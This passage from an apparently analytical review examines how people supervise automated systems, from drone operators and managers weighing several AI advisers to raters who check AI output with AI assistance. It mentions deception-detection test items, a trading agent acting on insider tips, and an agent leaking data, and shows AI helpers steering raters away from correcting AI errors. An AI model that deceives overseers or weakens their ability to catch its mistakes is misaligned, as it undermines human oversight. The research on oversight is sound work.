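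Even five drones is optimistic, because each needs 30 seconds of attention in every 150, which keeps the operator busy all the time. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites studies in which performance dropped significantly once operators were busy more than 70 percent of the time. The share of time she is busy equals the number of drones divided by the fan-out. A 70 percent limit therefore allows three drones instead of five, and two instead of three after the neglect time has halved.

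The formula also assumes that no vehicle ever has to wait. In practice, two may need help at once, or the operator may not notice that one needs help. Cummings and Mitchell add both delays to the interaction time:

fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1.

A 30-second wait reduces the fan-out of the drone in the example from 5 to 3. If its neglect time also halves, the fan-out falls to 2.

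To estimate these delays, Cummings and Mitchell asked 12 people, most of them officers or officer cadets, to supervise four simulated combat drones in two half-hour sessions. One session contained seven events that required a change of plan, and the other contained 13. Three people used each of four versions of a planning aid:

- a table of times and targets
- a colour-coded timeline with the same information
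- a timeline that also highlighted busy periods and recommended changes to the schedule
- a timeline with software that armed and fired the weapons itself unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds

Delays were longest when a drone needed attention and the operator did not realise it. These delays averaged 264 seconds, compared with 35 seconds for waiting in a queue and 82 seconds while the operator worked on a problem. Cummings and Mitchell counted an operator as unaware if a drone needed help and she was taking no action, so the 264 seconds may include time she spent studying the screen or thinking. Even so, the gap is large enough to suggest that operators lost more time by failing to notice problems than by having too many to solve.

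In the busier session, adding the delays lowered the predicted fan-out by 36 to 67 percent, depending on the aid. The aid that recommended schedule changes sometimes created a new conflict when it solved one, and participants became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they lost track of the drones. In the busier session, they left drones waiting in queues significantly longer than participants whose aid fired the weapons itself.

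The smallest reduction, 36 percent, was for the aid that fired the weapons itself. But its users destroyed more targets by mistake than users of the other versions did, according to Chen and colleagues' summary of a 2006 paper that appears to describe the same experiment. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues describe a similar problem in a study by Dunlap and colleagues (2006), in which operators supervised four, six or eight combat drones. The operators got used to accepting the drones' proposals, which were usually correct, and attacked more objects that were not targets under higher levels of automation. A fan-out based only on time can therefore favour the system that lets the most serious errors through.

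The reductions of 36 to 67 percent were calculated rather than observed, since every participant had four drones. Waiting times also depend on the number of drones (an operator with one never has a queue), so delays measured with four are a poor basis for predicting performance with ten. Cummings and Mitchell present their formula as an upper limit and warn against generalising from so few participants.

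Chen and colleagues summarise several other experiments that did vary the number of vehicles. In one, people with four ground robots completed more inspections than people with two, but eight robots brought no further gain. The average time a robot waited for its inspection more than doubled when the number of robots rose from two to four. In another, people searching for disaster victims found more with eight robots than with four or twelve. These results fit the idea that waiting eventually cancels the benefit of extra machines, but the experiments did not vary the reliability of an aid.

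Published estimates of how many vehicles one person can control range from five combat drones on a demanding mission to twelve missiles that steer themselves. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues consider these estimates hard to compare because researchers define control differently and give the vehicles different amounts of autonomy.

### How many errors escape

Fan-out measures how many vehicles an operator can keep working, but it doesn't measure how many mistakes she misses. Counting the outputs she is responsible for, such as proposed routes or targets, makes more sense for estimating that. In an experiment by Galster and colleagues (2006) with four, six or eight drones, the number of targets affected operators' perceived workload more than the number of drones did.

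Let n be the number of outputs and e the share that are wrong. The operator has time to check k of them, chooses them at random and finds a share d of the errors in those she checks. If there are fewer than k outputs, she checks them all, so the number of checks is min(n, k). On average there are e × n errors, and she finds e × d × min(n, k) of them. The rest escape:

escaped errors = e × (n − d × min(n, k)).

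In the table's example, she can check ten outputs (k = 10) and finds 80 percent of the errors in them (d = 0.8).

| Outputs | Her catch rate | Escaped errors when 10% are wrong | Escaped errors when 20% are wrong | Added by the drop in quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 80% | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 20 | 40% | 1.2 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| 40 | 20% | 3.2 | 6.4 | 3.2 |

The operator can check up to ten outputs and misses a fifth of the errors in them. Any outputs beyond ten go unchecked, so the operator misses all of their errors. With 40 outputs instead of ten, the same drop in quality therefore adds 16 times as many missed errors.

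However, the harm does not grow with the number of outputs when measured as a ratio, because doubling the error rate doubles the escaped errors in every row. Two researchers with the same data could therefore disagree about whether wider responsibility makes unreliable support worse, if one compared absolute numbers and the other compared ratios. The absolute number matters more to someone who answers for the consequences, since 3.2 additional wrong targets do more harm than 0.2.

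The calculation assumes that she chooses her checks at random. A good confidence display would let her catch more errors. Suppose a display flags ten of the 40 outputs, and these contain half of the errors. If she checks those ten, she misses 2.4 errors instead of 3.2 at the 10 percent error rate. If the error rate doubles and the flags remain equally good, she misses 4.8 instead of 6.4. But if the display flags none of the outputs with new errors, she misses 6.4, the same as with random checks. The display can therefore stop helping when errors become more common, if it doesn't detect whatever is making the system worse.

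The calculation also assumes that d stays at 0.8. Checking ten of the 40 outputs carefully finds 20 percent of all the errors, so checking all 40 for a quarter of the time each would be worthwhile if the operator found more than that. She might find a smaller share of errors as her other work increases, as people did in the flight-simulator experiments when they had several tasks. More frequent errors could make her more alert and help her find a larger share.

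The operator may also make fewer checks when quality falls, because correcting errors takes time. Suppose she has ten minutes, each check takes one minute and each error she finds takes four more to correct. She can then check about 7.6 outputs when 10 percent are wrong, but only 6.1 when 20 percent are. With 40 outputs, the drop in quality now adds 3.6 escaped errors instead of 3.2. With ten outputs, it adds 0.6 instead of 0.2, because she no longer has time to check them all. A programmer who reviews the work of several coding agents faces the same limit if she has to fix the errors she finds.

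The operator's best response depends on whether errors occur independently, although the averages in the formula do not. If all the drones run the same faulty software, their errors may occur together. The operator could then limit the damage by stopping the whole group after finding one error, if she recognises that the others share the fault.

### What research on human managers adds

Management writers were discussing span of control, the number of subordinates one manager supervises, before anyone supervised drones. In 1933, the consultant V. A. Graicunas argued that a manager has to deal with subordinates individually, in groups, and in their relationships with each other. By his count, a manager with n subordinates has n × (2^(n−1) + n − 1) relationships to think about, which is 44 for four subordinates, 100 for five and 222 for six. The management theorist Lyndall Urwick set the limit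 at five or six subordinates if their work interlocks.

Graicunas's count exaggerates the burden, since few managers have to think about every possible grouping. But it shows a weakness of fan-out, which assumes the vehicles are independent. If one drone's delay forces three others to change course, the operator has four problems to solve.

Herbert Simon, who studied how organisations make decisions, objected in the 1940s that narrow spans add layers of management. In the escaped-error example, when 10 percent of outputs are wrong, four operators with ten outputs each would let through 0.8 errors in total, compared with 3.2 for one operator with all 40. However, the organisation would need to pay four people, and probably someone to coordinate them.

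A more recent economic model, by Luis Garicano (2000), closely resembles fan-out. Workers solve the problems they can and pass the rest to a manager. The number of workers she can help depends on how often they need help and how long helping takes. If each worker meets one problem an hour and passes on 10 percent of them, and each of those takes the manager half an hour, she can help 20 workers. If the workers become less able and pass on 20 percent, she can help only 10.

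In Garicano's model, workers know which problems they cannot solve, but machines often fail to detect such problems, which makes a wide span (many machines per operator) more dangerous than the model suggests. Chadwick (2006) gave operators one, two or four ground robots that sometimes carried out their instructions correctly in circumstances where the instructions no longer made sense. The robots could not detect this kind of error, so the operator had to notice it without an alert. According to Chen and colleagues, operators' limited attention did the most harm on this task. A robot that makes such an error sends no request for help, so an estimate of span based on those requests would count it as needing no supervision.

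## One manager with several AI advisers of unequal quality

A manager with several AI advisers may run out of time to check them all, just as a person supervising several drones may. She must also work out which adviser to believe and how far one adviser's mistakes should change her opinion of the others.

### Two agents with conflicting maps

In *Impact of Team Models in Hierarchical Human-Agent Decision-Making Teams*, Narayanan and Feigh (2025) asked 80 people to manage relief for a city after a storm. Each participant had to place food where many people lived and a generator where the power was out, while accounting for flooding and no-go areas. One AI agent suggested where to put the food, and another suggested where to put the generator.

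Participants could see maps of the population and the power cuts, each divided into 64 squares, but not the separate maps of flooding and no-go areas. Each agent combined those two into a condensed map for the participant. To check where the food should go, a participant could add the values on the population and condensed maps and look for the best block of four squares. This worked only if the condensed map was right, and the researchers designed each agent to succeed only half the time.

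The researchers divided the participants into four groups of 20. Two groups had consistent agents, whose condensed maps were always identical but were wrong in 6 of the 12 tasks. The other two had conflicting agents, which took turns supplying a wrong map, so the manager could find the right one by looking at the other agent's. For each type of agent, the researchers told one group how the agents tended to err and how this affected the maps, but did not tell the other group. After every task, participants saw a separate score for each placement.

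| Informed managers compared with uninformed ones | Consistent agents | Conflicting agents |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of decisions | No clear difference (p = 0.84) | Worse (p < 0.01) |
| Time per decision | Shorter (p < 0.001) | Shorter (p < 0.001) |
| Clicks to view information | Fewer (p < 0.001) | Fewer (p < 0.01) |
| Agreement with the agents' suggestions | Higher (p < 0.001) | Higher (p < 0.05) |
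| Reported effort and mental demand | No difference reported | Lower (p < 0.05) |

Narayanan and Feigh had expected informed managers to make better decisions. They suggest that uninformed managers noticed the conflict and became more vigilant, while the explanation gave informed managers an "illusion of understanding". Uninformed managers also took more time and clicked more, which fits this account. With consistent agents, the explanation could hardly have helped, because when the maps were wrong, managers had no correct map to choose.

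The paper puts more weight on improvement over time. With conflicting agents, informed managers gained about 1.0 point per task on a 100-point scale (p < 0.05), while uninformed managers gained about 0.6 (p = 0.14). But these rates differ by only about 0.5 points, with a standard error of roughly 0.6, so the experiment doesn't show that informed managers learned faster.

The explanation seems to have made people accept more suggestions without making them better at telling right ones from wrong ones. Narayanan and Feigh also conclude that people accepted more suggestions without following them blindly, because appropriate reliance did not differ between informed and uninformed managers. This measure is the share of suggestions that people accepted when right or rejected when wrong. But when half of the suggestions are right, people who accept more of them can keep the same score only by accepting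 more wrong ones as well as more right ones.

Participants also rated each agent on seven qualities, including competence and how often it caused trouble. The explanation made almost no difference to these ratings, except that with conflicting agents, managers who didn't get it thought the food agent caused trouble more often than informed managers did (p < 0.05). Narayanan and Feigh take this as a sign that managers without an explanation may misjudge equally competent agents. But seven ratings of two agents under two arrangements give 28 comparisons, and one or two would reach that level by chance. The experiment also can't show whether managers can identify the better of two advisers, because the two agents were equally good.

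### When one adviser's errors affect trust in another

*Enhancing component specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design* (Lopez, 2022) gives the example of a driver whose adaptive cruise control fails. Her trust is component-specific if she loses trust only in the cruise control, and system-wide if she also loses trust in the car's other automated systems.

In *System-wide versus component-specific trust using multiple aids* (2009), David Keller and Stephen Rice tested whether people judge each automated aid separately or place the same trust in all of them. Participants flew a simulated drone while watching two gauges, each with its own automated aid. Depending on the condition, an aid was right 100, 85 or 75 percent of the time. *What Are the Predictors of System-Wide Trust Loss in Transportation Automation?* (Rice, Winter and colleagues, 2016) reports that an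 unreliable aid reduced people's trust in the reliable one beside it. A related report, Keller and Rice's *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, describes 36 participants doing this kind of task.

With only two gauges, the unreliable aid made up half of the system. The spillover also appeared in later experiments with four and then eight gauges, and it was stronger for false alarms than for misses. In the experiment with eight gauges, only one aid was ever unreliable, and it was right 70 percent of the time. If the other seven were perfect, the aids averaged 96 percent accuracy, so even someone who judged them only as a group had good reason to trust them.

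In two surveys, Rice and colleagues also asked 94 people to imagine a flight on which the oxygen masks dropped by mistake, and 120 people to imagine a rental car with a faulty low-fuel light. They report that participants trusted unrelated devices, such as the autopilot or the brakes, less than people who imagined no failure did. But their main statistical test averages over all five devices in each survey, including the one that failed, so a large drop in trust in that device could account for much of the effect. The surveys also relied on what people said about imaginary failures and did not measure their behavior.

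*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) measured behaviour, but with one AI on three tasks instead of several advisers. The AI was right 30 percent of the time at checking grammar, 60 percent at planning trips and 90 percent at answering questions about pictures. The 240 participants saw ten questions per task and chose each time whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer. They then saw the right answer and estimated how likely the AI was to be right next time.

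Participants carried their opinion of the AI from one task to the next. When someone's estimate at the end of a task was ten points higher, their estimate at the start of the next task was about three points higher. This may be because some people were more optimistic about AI throughout. There is better evidence that experience with one task affected expectations of another. The researchers randomised the order of the tasks, and the AI's actual accuracy on the previous task also predicted the new estimate when they left participants' earlier estimates out of the analysis.

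A mistaken first estimate of an AI's accuracy can last, because participants changed their estimates only about half as much as the evidence warranted. Suppose a manager thinks an adviser is right 80 percent of the time and is as sure of this as if she had seen ten of its answers. One error should lower her estimate to about 73 percent, but if she adjusts only half as much as she should, she lowers it to about 76. Participants let the AI answer more often when they thought it was accurate, and less often when they were confident in themselves.

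Spillover can make a manager ignore a good adviser or follow a bad one. Suppose one adviser is right 90 percent of the time and another 60 percent, and they handle different cases. The manager's estimate of each adviser's accuracy moves three tenths of the way towards the other's, so she thinks they are right 81 and 69 percent of the time. She follows an adviser on its cases if she expects it to be more accurate than she would be alone, and otherwise decides for herself.

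| Her accuracy alone | What she does | Effect of the spillover |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | Decides all cases alone | Loses 5 points on the good adviser's cases |
| 75% | Follows only the good adviser | None |
| 65% | Follows both advisers | Loses 5 points on the bad adviser's cases |

The able manager makes too little use of the good adviser, and the weak manager relies too much on the bad one. Spillover doesn't harm the manager in the middle row because it doesn't change which advisers she thinks are better than she is. A survey of trust would show the same distortion in all three managers.

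Some spillover is reasonable. A faulty fuel light may mean that the rental company neglects its cars, and two AI advisers built on the same model may share its weaknesses. Biswas and colleagues treat starting afresh with each task as the rational standard, but a person who doesn't know how an AI's abilities vary can sensibly take its performance on one task as weak evidence about another. Biswas and colleagues also cite a study by Richardson and colleagues in which one algorithm's poor performance made people less willing to use unrelated algorithms. This algorithm aversion is harder to justify because it extended to systems that had made no mistake.

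### Good advice and good weighting

A manager who judges each adviser separately still has to combine their recommendations. Earlier research on human teams treated this skill as separate from the quality of the advice. *Decision Making in Teams*, by Ilgen, Major and colleagues, gives the example of a factory buying a robot. An engineer, a production manager, a purchasing agent and the future operator each know something the others don't, and may disagree about how much the price matters.

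*Multilevel Theory of Team Decision Making* (Hollenbeck, Ilgen and colleagues, 1995) proposed that the accuracy of a team with a leader depends on three things. Team informity is how much of the relevant information the team has. Staff validity is how well the members' recommendations predict the right answer. Hierarchical sensitivity is how well the leader weights each recommendation. *A proposed improvement to the multilevel theory for hierarchical decision-making teams* (Kang, 2015) reduced these to the quality of the members' recommendations and the leader's weighting of them.

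Weighting advisers equally can waste a good adviser's advice. In a hypothetical example, three advisers answer the same yes-or-no question, and their errors are independent. A leader who weights them equally follows the majority. The best weight for each adviser is the log odds of that adviser being right. An adviser who is right 90 percent of the time gets a weight of ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2, and one who is right 60 percent of the time gets about 0.4.

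| Accuracy of the three advisers | Equal weighting | Best weighting |
|---|---|---|
| 90%, 60%, 60% | 79.2% | 90% |
| 90%, 70%, 70% | 86.8% | 90% |
| 90%, 80%, 80% | 92.8% | 92.8% |

In the top row, the leader loses almost 11 percentage points of accuracy by letting two weak advisers outvote a strong one. She would gain more by following the strong adviser alone than by replacing the weak ones with advisers who are right 70 percent of the time and still counting votes. In the bottom row, equal weighting is best because two advisers who are each right 80 percent of the time are stronger evidence when they agree than one who is right 90 percent of the time. Counting votes and following the strong adviser are equally accurate when the two weaker advisers are each right 75 percent of the time.

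If the two weak advisers run on the same model and always give the same answer, equal weighting is much worse. They then decide every vote, and the team in the top row is right only 60 percent of the time.

Leaders seem to notice differences in quality between advisers but adjust too little for them. *Incorporating Feedback Into the Military Decisionmaking Process to Improve Decisionmaking Performance* (Smith, 1998), a US Army monograph, describes experiments by the Swedish researchers Berndt Brehmer and Roger Hagafors. When one expert was less able than the others, decision-makers relied on that expert slightly less, but still too much. A similarly small correction would make no difference in the top row of the table. If the leader gives each weak adviser 60 percent of the strong adviser's weight, the two weak advisers together still outvote the strong one, and she stays at 79.2 percent.

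Experience may not correct this. Hollenbeck, Ilgen and colleagues (1998), in *Extending the multilevel theory of team decision making*, tested 95 four-person teams on a simulated naval task. According to Smith, experience improved the members' recommendations, but the leaders' weighting did not simply improve with it. Teams that got feedback on how they had reached their decision, including how the leader had weighted each member, did better than teams that learned only the outcome. The advisers in these experiments were people, and a leader may judge software differently, but the math of weighting advice is the same.

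### When the manager cannot tell which adviser was wrong

Giving managers feedback on how they weight their advisers requires somebody to know which adviser was right, but often the only result is a joint one that arrives later. Machine learning researchers call the problem of working out which earlier action caused a result "credit assignment". Parakh and Feigh (2026), in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, studied it with a naval battle game in which each participant commanded five aircraft. One AI advised how many to send to defend the participant's carrier, and another advised how many to send to attack the enemy's. Participants decided once a minute for up to seven minutes, then got a final score. The analysis covers 26 people, who each played six games.

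After bad games, participants who had attacked early often switched to attacking late, but after good games they tended to keep their timing (p = 0.002 for the difference in pattern). The timing of the defence mattered more to the score. The defence adviser tended to recommend sending several aircraft as soon as the enemy arrived, but sending them later and gradually was associated with higher scores. Parakh and Feigh conclude that participants blamed the wrong part of their strategy, and in effect the wrong adviser.

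The evidence for this conclusion is weaker than it looks. The main analysis of attack timing includes only pairs of games in which the participant's overall strategy stayed the same, so it could not have detected participants correcting their defence. A wider analysis let the defence vary and found a similar pattern, but it did not compare how often participants changed each part. The paper also reports that participants who used the defence the AI recommended often changed strategy after a bad game. Delaying an attack also keeps aircraft in reserve for defence, so participants who delayed may have correctly blamed the defence. The researchers asked participants about each adviser's mistakes but did not analyse the answers.

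The game shows that results can be a misleading guide to the quality of advisers. Participants had poorly trained advisers in the easy games and fully trained ones in the harder games, but their scores tended to be highest in the easy games, so anyone who judged the advisers by score would have tended to prefer the worse ones.

Collecting more results may not help a manager work out which adviser is weaker. Suppose each plan works only if both advisers are right, one is right 90 percent of the time and the other 60 percent, and their errors are independent. Plans then succeed 54 percent of the time. They would succeed equally often if the two advisers swapped abilities, or if each were right about 73 percent of the time, so the manager cannot distinguish these cases from the plans' successes and failures alone, however many plans are tried.

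She could find out which adviser is worse by doing one adviser's job herself, then the other's. If she is right 75 percent of the time, the plan succeeds in 45 percent of cases when she replaces the good adviser and 67.5 percent when she replaces the bad one. But she would need roughly 40 results under each arrangement to tell these rates apart with reasonable confidence, and participants in the naval game played only six games. She would learn much sooner from separate scores for each adviser's part, like those for food and the generator in the storm experiment.

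## Raters who check AI output with AI help

In the experiments so far, people used AI advice to judge something else, such as a mammogram or a job application. AI developers also pay people to judge the output of AI systems. They use these judgements to train models, test them before release and look for harmful behaviour afterwards. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, raters pick the better of two answers, and the developer trains the model to produce more answers like the ones they preferred. If raters prefer answers that sound right but are wrong, the model learns to produce more of those.

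Checking AI output gets harder as the output gets longer and more complex. A rater can check a two-sentence answer quickly, but she may spend an hour on a transcript of an AI agent handling a company's invoices and still miss the one payment that went to the wrong account. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people cannot reliably catch agents' errors by reviewing output alone. Developers therefore want a second AI to help the rater, an approach called amplified or scalable oversight.

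An AI helper may make the same mistakes as the model under review, leading a rater who follows it to approve them. The form of help seems to matter a good deal. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) found in *Human-AI Complementarity* that an AI assistant made people more accurate at checking facts. But showing them the AI's verdict, explanation and confidence led to over-reliance, while showing only search results and evidence led to more appropriate trust.

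### What people can add

In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) extended this work to eight sets of safety-related tasks. Rishub Jain of Sampura Research led the study, with authors at the UK AI Security Institute and several universities. Raters decided, for example, whether a household robot should carry out a task, whether an AI's message was deceptive, and which of two replies a user had preferred.

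The 416 raters, recruited online, gave 35,613 judgements on 3,957 items. Each item got three judgements without help and three with each of two kinds of help. The most common answer in each set of three counted as the committee's answer. Two AI models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, also answered the items on their own.

Shi and colleagues define two quantities. The opportunity is the share of items on which the committee is right and the AI wrong, and the risk is the share on which the committee is wrong and the AI right:

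opportunity = Pr(committee right and AI wrong)

risk = Pr(committee wrong and AI right).

An ideal chooser would pick the right answer whenever either side had it, so

accuracy of the ideal chooser = Pr(AI right) + opportunity.

A perfect chooser would beat the better of the two sides by the smaller of the opportunity and the risk. Nobody could build one, because it would need the correct answers in advance, but its accuracy is the upper limit for any method that picks between the two.

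The next table gives the results for unassisted committees and Sonnet, converted to 1,000 items.

| | Sonnet right | Sonnet wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Committee right | 498 | 127 |
| Committee wrong | 155 | 220 |

The committees were right on 62.5 percent of items and Sonnet on 65.3 percent, while the ideal chooser would be right on 78.0 percent. The ideal chooser would do even better if the committees' mistakes were unrelated to Sonnet's, because the committees would have been right on about 217 of the 347 items that Sonnet got wrong, instead of 127.

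A second AI would add less than the people did. On the held-out test items, a method that always picked the correct answer when either Sonnet or Gemini gave it would score 74.9 percent. The same method would score 78 to 79 percent if it chose between the committee and either one of the models. The human contribution was especially clear on one group of robot tasks, where committees refused 48 unsafe tasks that Sonnet accepted, and Sonnet refused only two unsafe tasks that the committees accepted. The committees were also overcautious, refusing 15 safe tasks that Sonnet accepted.

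### Two kinds of help

In the first kind of help, Sonnet wrote up to three candidate answers, each with a short argument for it. Shi and colleagues showed raters these answers in random order and without Sonnet's confidence, to avoid steering them towards its top answer.

In the second, Gemini broke the question into subtasks and answered each one several times. If its answers mostly agreed, it filled in the answer for the rater to accept or edit. Otherwise it left the subtask to her. Gemini then either broke the unresolved parts down further or combined the answers into a final response for her to review.

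The table shows how often the committees were right. Shi and colleagues report the first and last columns, and the middle column follows from their other figures.

| Help | All items | Items the AI got right | Items the AI got wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, compared with Sonnet | 62.5% | 76% | 36.7% |
| Candidate answers from Sonnet | 61.7% | 84% | 20.6% |
| None, compared with Gemini | 62.5% | 78% | 36.2% |
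| Subtasks from Gemini | 64.5% | 89% | 21.8% |

The last column is the catch rate. Unassisted raters never saw the AI's answer, so their figure shows how often their judgement would have corrected it. With either kind of help, this rate fell by about two fifths, although overall accuracy changed by at most two points. Per 1,000 items, the candidate answers led the committees to about 48 more right answers where Sonnet was right and about 56 fewer where it was wrong.

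Whether this is a bad trade depends on what the judgements are for. If a company needs correct labels and would use the committee's answers on their own, only the first column matters, and the subtasks helped a little. If the committee is there to check the AI, agreeing with more of the AI's right answers changes nothing, while every lost correction leaves an error uncorrected. The ideal chooser's accuracy would fall from 78.0 to about 72 percent with the candidate answers, and from 76.6 to about 71 percent with the subtasks.

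Help also made raters worse at spotting unsafe plans. On robot plans that spelled out unsafe actions, committees were right 89.7 percent of the time without help, 81.2 percent with candidate answers and 84.9 percent with subtasks. Accuracy on safe plans rose, so the help may have made raters more willing to approve any plan rather than worse at telling safe plans from unsafe ones.

Hiding Sonnet's preference did not stop raters from following it. On the deception tasks, when Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong but another candidate was right, only 11 percent of the raters who picked a candidate chose the right one. One item concerned a trading agent that bought shares after insider tips and told its manager that it had considered the tips. The reference answer was that this report was not deceptive, and all three unassisted raters agreed. Sonnet's argument for the opposite answer was that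 the agent was trying to obscure the basis for the trade, while its argument for the right answer referred only to "partial disclosure". All three raters who saw these arguments chose the wrong answer. The raters may have inferred Sonnet's preference from the wording, which was more forceful for the answer it favoured.

Raters often had little left to do on the subtasks. On questions about different cultures, Gemini filled in 96 percent of the subtasks and left none blank in 86.5 percent of sessions. In one comparison of two replies, it filled in every subtask in a way that favoured the wrong reply. The three raters with this help took between 57 and 347 seconds, compared with 27 to 80 seconds for raters without it. All three got the item wrong, so their longer times were not a sign of careful checking.

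### How much the comparison can show

Shi and colleagues describe their comparisons as observational. They collected the judgements with and without help in separate studies, and their records do not show that they assigned raters at random. This matters most for the unsafe plans, because just 11 people made all the unassisted judgements about robot tasks, and they may have been more cautious than the 21 who saw candidate answers and the 43 who saw subtasks.

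Raters with AI help did better than those without it on items where the AI was right and worse where it was wrong, as one would expect of people who follow advice. Differences between raters are a weaker explanation for this overall pattern, since less able raters would have done worse on every kind of item.

Sonnet and Gemini were also at a disadvantage as helpers on two datasets, one of factual questions and one about cultures, because they could search the web when they answered alone but not when they helped the raters. On the factual questions, accuracy fell by 26.3 points with candidate answers. Without that dataset, the candidate answers would have raised overall accuracy by about one point instead of lowering it by 0.8.

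The lack of search could also explain much of the fall in the catch rate, but probably not all of it. With candidate answers, the committees made about 220 fewer corrections across all the items. On the two datasets in question, unassisted committees had corrected Sonnet only about 165 times. Even if the candidate answers had eliminated all of those corrections, at least 55 of the lost corrections must have been on other datasets.

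Each kind of help came from a different model, so the study can't show whether subtasks are more helpful than candidate answers or Gemini is more helpful than Sonnet. The raters were crowd workers with some experience of AI tasks, and specialists might have resisted more of the wrong advice.

Some of the "wrong" advice may have been right. The datasets' reference answers only had to be at least 90 percent accurate, and any errors would be concentrated among the items where the AI seemed to be wrong. Shi and colleagues found one such case when they looked for examples of over-reliance. Raters had followed the AI's verdict that an agent was suspicious, which contradicted the reference answer, but the transcript showed the agent leaking data.

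### Choosing between the answers afterwards

Another approach doesn't change how the raters work, but chooses between their answer and the AI's afterwards. Shi and colleagues tried three rules for choosing. The first took the answer with higher confidence, the second took the raters' answer whenever the AI's confidence fell below a threshold, and the third used both confidence scores to predict which answer would be right.

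They tested these rules in 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure, adjustment to the confidence scores, and pairing of people with AI. Even with the best rule for each combination, accuracy averaged 0.3 points lower than that of the better side alone. They chose the best rule by its test results, which favors the rules, but they also identified the better side in hindsight, which makes it harder for the rules to beat.

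The rules did slightly better when the datasets were pooled. Taking the more confident answer between unassisted committees and Sonnet gave 67.9 percent accuracy on the test items, compared with 67.0 percent for Sonnet alone. The ideal chooser would have scored 79.1 percent, so the rule achieved less than a tenth of the possible gain.

The rules failed mainly because confidence is a poor guide to who is right. Given one random item that Sonnet got right and one that it got wrong, Sonnet was more confident about the right one 73 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. For agreement among the raters, the figure was 64 percent. Sonnet was also often confident when it missed a danger. On unsafe robot tasks, it gave the same wrong answer all five times on 39 items that the committee got right. The rule kept the AI's answer in a tie, so even a unanimous committee could not overturn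 these answers.

A cautious threshold causes little harm but has little benefit. With Gemini, the threshold rule used the committee's answer on only 54 of 3,163 items and made only 15 of the 418 available corrections.

AI help for raters can undo the benefit of deferring to them when the AI's confidence is low. On the item about the trading agent, Sonnet answered wrongly, but its confidence was low enough that the threshold rule deferred to the committee. Raters working alone would have corrected the error, but those who had seen Sonnet's arguments gave the same wrong answer.

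### An earlier study with two candidate answers

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested similar methods with GPT-5-mini a few months earlier. Jain also led that study, so the two are not independent replications. The AI was 68.9 percent accurate, compared with 49.9 percent for committees of raters. The opportunity was only 8.9 percent, and the best rule for choosing between answers gained 0.4 points, or about four of 952 test items. On the deception tasks, the AI's confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones.

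Xu and colleagues offered raters help only on items where the AI had been least confident. Raters saw the AI's two most likely answers, with explanations. The test covered 122 items, of which the AI had answered 46 correctly and 76 incorrectly.

| | Raters alone | Raters shown two answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 43.5% | 60.9% | +17.4 points (p = 0.006) |
| AI wrong | 19.3% | 24.6% | +5.3 points (p = 0.213) |

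Xu and colleagues interpret this as over-reliance, because the help had a clear benefit only when the AI was right. But accuracy did not fall when the AI was wrong, unlike in the later study, so these results don't show that raters gave up more right answers than they gained. The effects of the help when the AI was right and when it was wrong are also not clearly different, since they are 12 points apart with a standard error of roughly 7.

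When the AI was wrong, 61 percent of responses adopted one of its suggestions. Some of those suggestions must have been right, because 22 percent of these responses were correct. Of the responses that rejected the suggestions, 28.9 percent were correct, so rejecting them helped little. Raters seldom knew the answers to these items with or without help, so wrong advice could not lower their accuracy much. Some of the raters who worked "alone" may also have had help, since the instructions let them use other AI tools as long as they did not rely on them exclusively.

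Breaking questions into subtasks produced no correct final answers on the deception items. For a conversation about gardening, for example, GPT-5-mini wrote subtasks about gardening instead of about whether the AI in the conversation was behaving suspiciously. Shi and colleagues then had the model state the overall question and explain how each subtask related to it. With that change, committees using subtasks did slightly better than unassisted ones on one set of deception tasks and about ten points better on another. The raters, items and models also differed, so the new instructions may not explain all of the improvement.

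### Court cases with the evidence attached

In a default judgment, a court rules for the plaintiff because the defendant never responded. The Los Angeles trial court, the largest in the United States, reviews up to 30,000 requests a year for default judgments over consumer debts. Its attorneys have about four minutes per case to check more than a dozen legal requirements. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment and found that 4 percent had defects that should have prevented the judgment.

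They then built an assistant that marks each requirement as satisfied or not. It first extracts passages from the case file, and software confirms that they appear there. The assistant bases its explanation on the confirmed passages, and the reviewer can see each passage highlighted on its page.

Worledge and colleagues randomly assigned 66 law students to review cases with or without this assistant. After 80 minutes of training, the students had up to ten minutes for each of 12 cases. The assisted students' accuracy on the requirements was 5.3 percentage points higher, and they took 25.9 percent less time. Averaged over the seven requirements, accuracy was about 88 percent for unassisted students, 93 percent for the assistant alone and 94 percent for assisted students. The difference between the last two figures is too small to establish complementarity.

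The assisted students caught most of the assistant's mistakes. If they caught 60 percent, for example, they would have corrected errors on about 4 percent of requirements and introduced new ones on about 3 percent by rejecting correct recommendations. But the study also found some over-reliance, in that students with the assistant tended to be right less often than students without it when its recommendations were wrong. So the assistant seems to have lowered the catch rate here too, though by less than the helpers did in Shi and colleagues' study. Its benefits elsewhere outweighed the loss.

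The study provides less evidence about the mistake the court most needs to avoid, approving a defective claim. Only 11 of the 204 reviews in each group concerned a case with a defect serious enough to prevent judgment. Assisted students rejected the claim in nine of their 11 reviews, and unassisted students in eight. Much of the improvement came from assisted students rejecting fewer valid claims. The website also marked unfinished requirements as satisfied when time ran out, which may have made the slower, unassisted students appear to miss defects they had not reached.

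### Why assistance worked better in court

Much of the difference in overall accuracy may come from how often the AI was right. Suppose Sonnet had been right 93 percent of the time, like the court assistant, and its candidate answers had changed the committees' accuracy by the same amounts as before, both on items it got right and on items it got wrong. The committees would have gained between five and six points overall instead of losing 0.8. The law students gained about as much, although their catch rate fell by less.

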